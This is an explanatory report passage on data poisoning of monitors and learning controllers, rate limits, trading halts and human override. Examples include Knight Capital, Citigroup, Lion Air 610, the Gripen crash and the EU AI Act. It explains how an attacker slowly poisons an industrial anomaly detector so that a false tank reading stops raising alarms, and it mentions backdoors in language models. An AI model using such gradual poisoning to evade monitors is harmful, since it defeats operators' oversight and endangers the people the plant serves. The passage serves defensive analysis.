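Poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE, which performed almost as well as the original when there was no attack. This is good evidence that a better calculation can protect a monitor with little loss of performance, at least against attacks that make traffic more variable.

The NSA and its partners tell operators that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. That may be true of most incidents, but if operators use it to sort alarms, a patient attacker can avoid suspicion by making changes slowly. The slow attack on the network detector had appeared in print 16 years before this advice.

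### Detectors in industrial plants

A successful attack on an industrial plant's monitor could lead to physical damage. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied neural networks that learn to reproduce a plant's normal sensor readings. The detector raises an alarm if the network's output differs from the actual readings by more than a threshold throughout a series. Operators retrain such detectors on recent data that caused no alarm.

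The attacker in this study controls one sensor, such as the gauge in a water tank, and eventually wants to report a false level that makes the plant's controller overfill or empty the tank. An unpoisoned detector would flag that reading, so the attacker first sends milder false readings, each close enough to normal to pass, until the retrained detector accepts the planned false level. The detector must also keep accepting genuine readings, because a sudden rise in false alarms would alert the operator.

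The researchers used records from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore and simulated seven attacks on its tank gauges. They tried two methods of choosing the false readings, one simple and one more mathematical, each with detectors that examined two to 30 consecutive readings at a time.

| Readings examined together | Simple method: attacks hidden | False sequences needed | Mathematical method: attacks hidden | False sequences needed |
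|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Examining longer stretches helped because a false reading then had to be consistent with more of its neighbours. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. At the standard threshold of 0.2, a fifth of the range to which the researchers had scaled the readings, the two attacks that changed the gauge gradually needed only one or two false sequences. The table shows those two attacks and a third at a threshold of 0.1, and all but one of the failures occurred among these three.

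Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could have been as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms in the plant's records. The weakness therefore came partly from a setting that an operator could have tightened. A plant whose readings vary more over the years might need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector and already controlled a sensor. An outsider would have less access, although the researchers point out that some plants have unguarded sensors spread over a large area. The detector also used only three or four of the plant's 51 recorded signals for each attack. With more signals, it might have detected that water was still flowing into a supposedly empty tank.

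Tests like these can make a monitor look safer than it is. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes attempts to poison the same type of detector with artificial signals. It reports that researchers could not hide larger attacks without setting off an alarm, and could not hide any significant attack that went beyond the signal's normal range. Later that year, Kravchik and colleagues managed both on artificial signals, and concluded that an attacker with unlimited time could hide almost any attack. A monitor that survives the attacks its designers thought of may still fail against others, so a proof is worth having where one exists.

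### Where the first warning appears

An operator can watch the incoming data, the fitted model or the results of the model's actions. Suppose a false order enters a trading firm's records at ten in the morning and the firm refits its model that night. A check on the data could flag the order immediately. Comparing the model with an older version can't reveal the effect until after the refit, and poor results can't appear until the new model trades the next day. Even then, the firm may need weeks to tell whether poor results come from the model or from chance.

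Watching the data gives the earliest warning, but also the least specific one. Most unusual records do no harm, and staff who receive a hundred alarms a day will stop reading them. A change in the model is stronger evidence that something matters, and staff can still detect it before the model acts, so a firm that can make only one careful check should probably check the model for changes. It can't do this in time if the system learns after every record, because each change takes effect at once.

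Results are the least reliable guide where feedback is strong. In the coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that feedback can also shift the pattern of the incoming data. An alarm about changed data could then be caused by a change in the market, an attacker or the program's own trades. A firm could test the last possibility by stopping the program during randomly chosen hours and checking whether the pattern persists, though it would miss trades during those hours.

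Machines usually give clearer results. In the poisoned reactor, a deviation of 0.01 degrees that should have vanished within a minute would have grown to 0.16 degrees after four minutes. A monitor comparing expected and measured deviations could raise an alarm then, about six minutes before the deviation passed 10 degrees. The monitor would need accurate live readings, which the operators at Natanz did not have during the Stuxnet attack.

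### Official guidance and the EU's AI Act

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages owners of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the agencies' advice. Much of that advice is ordinary computer security, such as encryption and limits on who can open files. These measures protect data an operator already has, but do little to stop a stranger from sending false data through a public channel.

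The agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of very large datasets, and call such filtering a "best-effort endeavor". They also want operators to revalidate a model whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. A firm that retrains monthly can do this, but a system that learns from every record would need an automatic test after each one.

If there are only a few poisoned examples, the agencies suggest adding more clean data to outnumber them. This does help the price predictor, but later in 2025 Souly and colleagues found that it did not protect language models from a backdoor.

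In the EU, some of these precautions will become legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the part of the AI Act that covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in systems the Act defines as high-risk. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data, and the text explicitly names data poisoning. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also do all they can to prevent feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data the systems receive later.

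The article therefore covers both data poisoning and feedback, but in separate paragraphs. It sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum share of untrusted data or a maximum loop gain, and leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The wording on feedback concerns biased outputs, which fits a lender whose refusals shape its later data better than it fits a trading program that amplifies price moves. A more general duty, to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, is closer to the trading case.

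Article 15 does not yet oblige the operator of a high-risk system to check its training data for poisoning. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

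## Rate limits and trading halts

Operators need time to notice that a system has gone wrong, and the system keeps acting in the meantime. A rate limit caps how fast the system may act or change what it has learned, so the harm is at most the permitted rate multiplied by the time needed to detect the problem and stop the system.

Suppose a firm lets a trading program buy at most $2 million of shares a minute, and its staff need five minutes to notice a fault and stop the program. The program can then buy at most $10 million of shares by mistake. The firm would lose $300,000 if the price of those shares fell 3% before it sold them, and $10 million if they became worthless. The $10 million limit is the same whether poisoned data, a false headline or a programming error caused the fault. Losses from short selling can exceed the value of the shares sold, because the price of a borrowed share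 can more than double before the program buys it back.

How quickly staff detect a problem matters as much as the cap. A poisoned model might trade only slightly worse and lose 0.1% on each purchase, which staff could easily overlook for a whole trading day of 390 minutes. If the program kept reselling what it bought, it could buy $780 million of shares in that time and lose $780,000.

A firm can also cap how fast a model changes. In the imaginary market described earlier, a runaway began when the learned response g rose from 0.80 to 1.05. If each night's refit may change g by at most 0.01, that rise takes at least 25 days. The firm has less time than that to act, because g could reach 1 after 20 days and 0.95 after 15, when the market would already multiply each shock by 20 instead of five. The cap also does not protect against a loss of liquidity, which can double the loop gain within minutes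 while the model stays the same.

The cap on how much each refit can change the model can make an attack harder to see. A jump of 0.25 in one night would be obvious, but 25 steps of 0.01 look like ordinary drift. A firm can avoid this by recording the change that each refit would have made without the cap. Staff would then see the 0.25 rise on the first night, even though the cap allowed only 0.01.

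A cap also slows adaptation to real change. If the market changes and the best value of g falls to 0.60, the capped model takes 20 days to reach it and overreacts to price moves throughout. In a machine, the delay can be dangerous. The poisoned reactor controller described earlier followed the rule u = 0.9x, which doubled each deviation, until new records moved the rule to u = −0.5x. If the operator had capped changes to the number in the rule at 0.1 a minute, the rule would have taken ten minutes to reach u = −0.1x, where deviations stop growing. By then, a deviation of 10 degrees would have grown to more than 300. An operator can reduce this risk by exempting a return to an older, tested setting from the cap.

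### Limits on orders and prices

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires US brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure. A broker must reject an order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says in its guide *Market Access* that the rule is meant to protect other traders and the stability of the financial system as well as the broker.

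The EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require similar checks on the price, value and volume of orders, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the firm's system must also switch it off until a member of staff turns it back on.

Limiting how fast each firm can trade does not ensure that their combined trading is safe for the market. Suppose 100 programs may each sell $2 million a minute, and a sale of $500 million lowers the price by 1%. Together they can lower the price by 0.4% a minute, or 0.8% if half the buyers have left. A limit can also loosen when it is most needed, as in the 2010 flash crash, when the large seller's limit rose with trading volume.

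Exchanges therefore limit price movements too. Under the US system of price bands, introduced after the flash crash, a share can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The band works as a rate limit on the price because it moves only as fast as the average.

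Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading when the S&P 500 index falls by set amounts in one day. JD Supra, a legal news service, listed the thresholds in March 2020 as 7%, 13% and 20%. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

These thresholds are too high for most false reports to trigger a halt. The false tweet of 2013, for example, lowered the index by only about 1%. A false report about one company could move its share price by 10% or more, which could trigger a price band.

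### Rushing to sell before a halt

A halt that traders can see coming may make them sell sooner. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they have a reason to sell before it starts. Their selling pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt, which gives others the same reason to sell. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

Traders selling ahead of a trading halt can raise the loop gain. Suppose each 1% fall normally leads to sales that lower the price by another 0.6%. When the index is within a percentage point of the halt threshold, traders trying to get out in time add sales that lower it by a further 0.5%. The gain rises from 0.6 to 1.1, so a fall that would have died out continues until it triggers the halt.

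*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. With a breaker, as prices neared the threshold, volatility rose sharply, trading increased and large falls became more likely, all of which made a halt more probable. Market data supported these predictions. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower share prices, because investors take the possible halt into account. Breakers can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, so the model does not imply that exchanges should abolish them.

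China's experience is the best-known case against circuit breakers. On 4 January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next day.

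*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined the two days and concluded that the breaker failed to stabilise the market, added to volatility and speculation, and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that rose to their own upper daily price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull towards that limit became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold. Traders may therefore hurry to buy as well as to sell before a halt, although the study looked at only a few such shares.

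Defenders of circuit breakers can reply that China's rule was badly designed and that its market was unusual, since individual investors do most of the trading. Share prices also kept falling for much of January after regulators removed the breaker, so it can't have caused the whole decline. Both points are fair, but they are a stronger defense of circuit breakers in general than of China's.

Changing what triggers a halt might reduce the rush to trade before it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* compares halts triggered by a price level with halts triggered by a level of volatility, and finds in theory that volatility triggers weaken the magnet effect. One possible reason is that traders can see exactly how far a price is from the 7% threshold but can't judge as easily when volatility will reach its threshold. The comparison doesn't study a real exchange, so the result is a suggestion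 for regulators to test.

### The share halts of 24 August 2015

The first serious test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, after steep falls in share prices around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 had dropped more than 5%. The E-mini futures contract had also fallen 5%, the most the exchange allowed before the opening, so traders couldn't use it to protect themselves against a larger fall or to judge how low others thought prices should go.

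Many of the securities that then hit their price bands were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange and represent part of a large portfolio. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, all in 327 of these funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in these funds, about 85% of the day's total. The two accounts are consistent if 1,278 was the total for all securities, because 85% of that is about 1,086. That is an average of more than three halts for each of the 327 funds, so many must have halted again after reopening.

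The halts probably made these funds harder to price. A fund normally trades close to the value of the stocks it holds because traders buy the fund when it falls below that value and sell the stocks. Suppose a fund holds equal dollar amounts of ten stocks, and two of them have stopped trading. If each of those two might be worth 20% less than its last price, the fund might be worth 4% less than the last prices imply. A cautious trader will buy it only at a discount of 4% or more, and may not buy at all if trading in the fund itself could halt before they can sell. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings that morning, as the SEC's chair told an advisory committee.

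Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) argue in *US Equity Market Structure* that the market worked for most of the day despite record trading and volatility, and that the severe problems occurred in the first hour. They worked for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and had a reason to defend them. But the SEC's staff also found fault with the opening procedures and the trading rules, according to The TRADE. A halt in one security does the most damage when related securities keep trading and nobody can reopen the halted one at a reliable price. After the five-second pause of 2010, the auction reopened trading at a reliable price.

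### The market-wide halts of March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. It had done so only once before, in 1997, according to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight*. Each halt followed a fall of 7% and lasted 15 minutes. On the first three days, prices fell that far at or soon after the opening, recovered slightly after the halt, then fell again and closed lower. On 18 March the halt came around midday, and the index closed more than 5% down. The fall never reached the second threshold of 13%.

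We can't judge from closing prices alone whether the halts helped, because investors had a real reason to sell. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that its own study found the halts effective. After trading resumed, returns stabilised on average, trading costs fell and selling pressure eased, according to the abstract reproduced by John Lothian News. Traders also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

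*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports less favourable results for the first moments after a halt, when volatility increased and the gap between the prices at which traders offered to buy and sell widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The two studies may differ on trading costs because one measured them immediately after the reopening and the other over a longer period.

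In an interview with MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, an economist who co-developed the magnet-effect model, questioned whether the market needed so many pauses during "a major fundamental shock". A pause can stop panic selling, but it doesn't reduce the severity of a pandemic, and it prevents people who need cash from selling.

The March 2020 halts provide only limited evidence against the magnet effect. On three of the four days, prices started at or near the threshold, so traders had minutes at most to sell before the halt. Prices approached the threshold gradually during normal trading only on 18 March. The wide gap between the 7% and 13% thresholds may also have weakened any magnet effect, because a second halt was not imminent when trading resumed after the first. China's thresholds were much closer together.

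### How a rate limit can make an aircraft unstable

A rate limit in a control loop can cause the instability it is meant to prevent, because a system that can't move fast enough responds late. Suppose a tank is 1 degree too hot, and its controller removes 1.2 degrees for every degree of deviation. With up-to-date readings, the next deviations are −0.2 and 0.04, and the tank soon settles. If each correction instead uses the reading from a minute earlier, the deviations are 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91. The swings grow because the controller is still cooling the tank when it should have started heating it.

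A rate limit causes this kind of delay only when commands are large. For example, suppose an aircraft's control surface (a movable panel that helps steer it) can turn at most 50 degrees a second. If the pilot commands swings of 5 degrees to either side once a second, the surface never has to turn faster than about 31 degrees a second, so it keeps up. If the commanded swings are 20 degrees, it would have to turn at up to 126 degrees a second to keep up. Instead, it moves at full speed all the time, reaches only 12.5 degrees to each side, and arrives at each peak about 0.14 seconds late.

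That is a long delay for a modern fighter. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Swedish manufacturer Saab, write that the control system of an unstable aircraft such as its Gripen typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees. An oscillation at the critical frequency can therefore lag by an eighth of a cycle, or 0.125 seconds at one cycle a second, before it starts to grow. The comparison is rough, because the surface also moves less than the pilot commanded. But a pilot who feels a weak response tends to push harder, which lengthens the delay.

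The Gripen crashed for this reason at an air display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes how the pilot came out of a slow left turn at about 300 km/h and briefly moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled further than he expected. When he corrected, the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed, and the delay between his commands and the aircraft's response grew. His further corrections came at the wrong moments and enlarged the swings, a pattern engineers call pilot-induced oscillation.

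The Gripen is naturally unstable, so a computer constantly moves the same control surfaces the pilot uses to keep it flying. Those surfaces can move only so fast, and the pilot's commands left too little of that speed for the computer to stabilize the aircraft. The aircraft became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after it began to leave the turn, and the pilot ejected less than four seconds later. He was unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

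A warning that the control surfaces had reached their speed limit appeared only after the pilot had lost control. Designers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, without checking how the delay would affect each one. Statens haverikommission also found that the pilot had flown lower and with the nose at a steeper angle than the display rules allowed, but it attributed the crash to an imbalance in the control system. Flaws in that system had also caused the crash of a Gripen prototype in 1989. Saab knew before the 1993 crash that a pilot could force the aircraft into such a stall, but had assumed that nobody would fly that way.

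Rate limits have played a part in many similar events. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) reports that control surfaces had reached a rate limit in most of the severe pilot-induced oscillations for which flight recordings exist. This alone doesn't prove that the limit caused the oscillations, because a pilot struggling with an oscillation that has another cause will also make large, fast movements.

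Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, gives stronger evidence from a flight of the X-15, an American rocket plane. Standard calculations, which ignore the rate limit, predicted that the plane would handle well, but it oscillated severely as it came in to land. When Klyde included the limit in the equations, they predicted the oscillation, at a much lower frequency. He concludes that in some aircraft the added delay alone can cause such an oscillation.

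Saab's remedy was new software for the Gripen, with 11 filters that limited the pilot's commands when the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, FlightGlobal reported. The surfaces no longer fell behind when the pilot suddenly reversed direction. *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators* (Hess and Snell, 1997) also describes using software rate limiters to improve the performance of an aircraft whose surfaces can't move fast enough.

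A plant operator worried about a poisoned controller might cap how fast it can move a valve. The cap would slow a bad controller, but it would also delay a good one during a large disturbance. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal this delay, because the commands would never reach the cap.

### Choosing what to limit

A limit is safest on an action that the system can stop at any moment without danger. A firm whose program is capped from buying more shares may miss a profit but is otherwise no worse off. The Gripen, however, crashes if a cap stops its computer from correcting quickly, and some trading is closer to this case. A program that buys when others panic lowers the market's loop gain, so a cap on its purchases weakens the correction. A program that has to sell $20 million of shares to reduce its risk, but can sell no more than $2 million a minute, needs at least ten minutes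 and may still be selling when the price has begun to recover.

Regulators could set tighter limits on orders that push the price further in the direction it is already moving. A learning system similarly needs limits that let it return quickly to a safe setting but move away from one only slowly. Both kinds of limit require somebody to know which direction is safe. In the reactor, a correction below 0.1 degrees per degree of deviation is too weak and one above 2.1 is too strong, so neither strengthening nor weakening the correction is always safe.

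A halt can also leave the cause of the instability in place. In the imaginary market with g at 1.05, a halt after a 5% rise stops the runaway, but the programs restart with the same learned response. If other traders have returned during the halt and liquidity is 20% higher, g falls to 0.875 and prices settle. If nobody has returned, the next small shock starts another runaway. The halt then helps only if someone uses it to find the faulty program and switch it off.

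## Human override

Switching off a faulty program is only one form of human override. People use the term for at least four powers.

| Power | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Permits each action in advance | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Cancels an action that the system has announced | The action goes ahead |
| Stopping | Halts the whole system | The system keeps running |
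| Taking over | Does the system's job by hand | The system stays in control |

Requiring a person to approve each action seems safest, because the system can't act if that person is absent or distracted, but it limits the system to the person's pace. Someone who spends ten seconds on each order can approve 360 an hour, and a fast trading program can send more than that in a second. A person with a veto can't keep up either, unless the system waits long enough for an objection. Stopping the system requires the least knowledge, because the person doesn't need to know which action is wrong, and taking over requires the most.

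Any form of human override works only if somebody notices the problem, understands it well enough to choose a response, has the authority to act, acts in time, and has a safe state to fall back on. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, override would work 59% of the time. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because a confusing event also takes longer to understand, which leaves less time to act.

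Official findings on three accidents show how these conditions fail. The causes were a botched software update, a typing mistake and a faulty sensor. None of the accidents involved data poisoning, and the systems followed fixed rules.

### Knight Capital: staff who looked for the fault before stopping

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to a technician who copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Customer orders activated this old code, which could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. The system made over 4 million trades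 from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to approve or veto. Staff could have approved the 212 customer orders, at one every 13 seconds, but this would have achieved nothing because those orders were correct.

Knight had early signs of trouble. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The positions were growing by more than that every second on average, but the limit did not block orders and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

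Technology staff searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Further customer orders then activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight's staff therefore noticed the problem early but did not understand it, and had no rule for when to disconnect. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on this. Staff can disconnect a system without knowing what is wrong with it, although a broker has some reason to hesitate because disconnecting also stops its customers' genuine orders. An automatic loss limit would have removed the need for a decision. Knight was the first firm the SEC (2013) penalised under Rule 15c3-5, on brokers' exposure limits, which had applied since 2011.

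An earlier mistake at Knight involved false data more directly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept generating price quotes from test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### Citigroup: a trader who approved the error twice

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

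The trader checked the total, but the field showing it depended on a data feed that had failed. The software used a price of −1 per unit and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. It then showed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning that a trader could dismiss, then clicked OK on a final box that gave the total as about $196 billion.

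Automatic controls did much better, blocking or suspending orders for $418 billion, or 94% of the total. The selling program also spread its sales over the day, so it sold only $1.4 billion in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. Even so, the firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

Alerts about 284 unusually large orders appeared within seconds. The team that normally watched for them had handed the job to another desk eight minutes earlier because of staff leave. That desk did not pass the alerts on. It was phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why share prices were falling. A second monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

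The trader was the first to notice the problem, at 09:07, after seeing a large and growing bet against European shares. Cancelling took several attempts and about three more minutes. At its average pace, the program would have sold another $300 million in that time. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK's banking supervisor, imposed a further £33.9 million.

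A warning that a person can dismiss is a form of human approval, so it protects only if the person reads it carefully. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, recommends making traders take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as entering the order again. Re-entry might have exposed this error, or the trader might have typed the number into the same wrong field again. A fixed limit on total order size would have worked in either case. The FCA found that such a limit would have stopped the entire order, and that Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

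### Lion Air 610: a system that undid the pilots' corrections

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, found in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and that pilots had not been told the system existed.

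The pilots noticed that something was wrong and had full authority to correct it. They raised the nose with a switch on the control wheel, but this overrode MCAS only temporarily. Each correction reset the system, which could push the nose down again about five seconds after they released the switch. This happened more than 20 times.

Another pair of switches would have cut power to the motor that MCAS used. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, used those switches and landed safely. The crew on the next flight mainly lacked understanding of the fault. Investigators found that pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The danger remained after the first crew landed because their record of the fault was incomplete and nobody repaired it before the aircraft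 flew again.

Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if two sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can overcome with the control column. A learning controller needs similar limits because it may treat a person's correction as a disturbance and counteract it.

### Why people miss failures

People who supervise a reliable system tend to check it less, a habit called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid did not flag and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

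Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had found similar errors among professional airline pilots a year earlier. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* draws on this research to argue that more capable systems are harder to supervise. That seems plausible, but supervision also depends on how consistent the system's reliability is and what other work the supervisor has. In flight simulations that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people with other tasks missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. The Citigroup desk covering for absent colleagues also had other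 work to do.

An operator can improve human override by assigning someone solely to monitor the system and by inserting occasional test faults, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray screens. These measures help less against targeted poisoning, because the system makes few visible errors before the harmful one, and by then its supervisors have had good reason to trust it for months.

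### Kill switches in trading

EU law requires a firm that trades by program to have a kill switch. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. It must know which program or trader sent each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with somebody who does.

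ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, though the firm does not need a single button for all its systems. Exchanges also need a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so.

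RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The Citigroup case suggests that raising alerts quickly is easier than acting on them quickly, since the alerts arrived almost at once but more than ten minutes passed before anyone acted.

A kill switch cancels orders but cannot undo trades. When Knight stopped, it held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. A 1% fall in all share prices would have cost it only about $3.5 million, because the two sides nearly balanced. But its own buying had pushed some prices up and its selling had pushed others down, so it stood to lose on both sides as prices returned to normal. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined positions. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage the positions they still hold after a shutdown.

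It also requires that a shutdown not create disorderly trading, which a firm can't guarantee alone. In the hypothetical market described earlier, 80 programs follow price moves, 20 bet on reversals, and the loop gain is 0.72. Switching off ten of the programs that follow price moves lowers the gain to 0.60, but switching off ten that bet on reversals raises it to 0.84. If many firms stop at once, buyers disappear, as they did in the flash crash of 2010.

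### Fallback controllers in plants and aircraft

A trading firm can stop and deal with its positions afterwards, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and many plants can't safely run without control. In the invented reactor, deviations grow by 10% a minute without a controller and double every minute under the poisoned one. If an operator notices the problem when the reactor is 0.5 degrees too hot but leaves the poisoned controller on, the deviation passes 10 degrees in the fifth minute. Switching it off delays this by almost half an hour, but the operator then needs another way to control the reactor.

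The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, provides an automatic override. A complex controller, which may be a learning system, normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers have verified in advance stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

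Suppose the reactor's deviation must never exceed 10 degrees, and the heating or cooling can change the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute. At 10 degrees, the reaction adds 1 degree in a minute and full cooling removes 2, so the simple controller can still recover. The monitor checks every minute and switches to the simple controller whenever the deviation is above 7.2 degrees. The worst a poisoned controller can do is apply full heat when the reactor is already too hot. If the deviation is 7.2 degrees at one check, full heat raises it to 1.1 × 7.2 + 2, or 9.92 degrees, by the next. The deviation therefore stays below 10 degrees whatever the learning controller does, and the simple controller needs at most eight minutes to bring the reactor back to its target.

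This works even if nobody notices or understands the poisoning. But the monitor needs accurate live readings, and the engineers need sound knowledge of the reactor. If they design and verify the simple controller using the same false records, it may fail too, as the theorem of Digge and colleagues shows.

The knowledge can be approximate, however. If the engineers knew only that deviations grow by at most 15% a minute, a switching point of 6.9 degrees would give the same guarantee. Such bounds may come from basic physics or a few separate tests.

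A trading firm can switch to a simple program that slowly sells off its positions, but it cannot guarantee the outcome, because how far each sale moves the price depends on other traders, who may be selling as well.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge be able to remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under the full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the system must halt "in a safe state".

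That phrase makes the duty stronger than a requirement for a stop button alone, because a developer has to work out what the safe state is. For the reactor, it might be the simple controller or an emergency shutdown. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is harder to meet, since an instruction made little difference to the airline pilots. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers have recognised their own bias.

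Article 14 would not have applied to Knight or Citigroup even if their systems had used AI. ESMA's 2026 briefing states that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review. Trading programs therefore remain mainly under RTS 6. The Act does cover AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but its duties for those systems will not apply before December 2027.

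### Restarting after poisoning

A poisoned model will repeat its error when staff switch it back on, because the fault is in what it has learned rather than in code that the firm can repair. Calm prices or a steady temperature after a stop do not show that a restart is safe, because the stop itself may have caused them.

Staff therefore need a version that they know to be clean. Going back to an earlier one and assuming it is safe can make matters worse, as Knight's staff discovered when they removed the new software. ESMA's briefing says that a firm should consider retesting its program after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Even if staff can stop a system in seconds, restarting it carefully could therefore take days.

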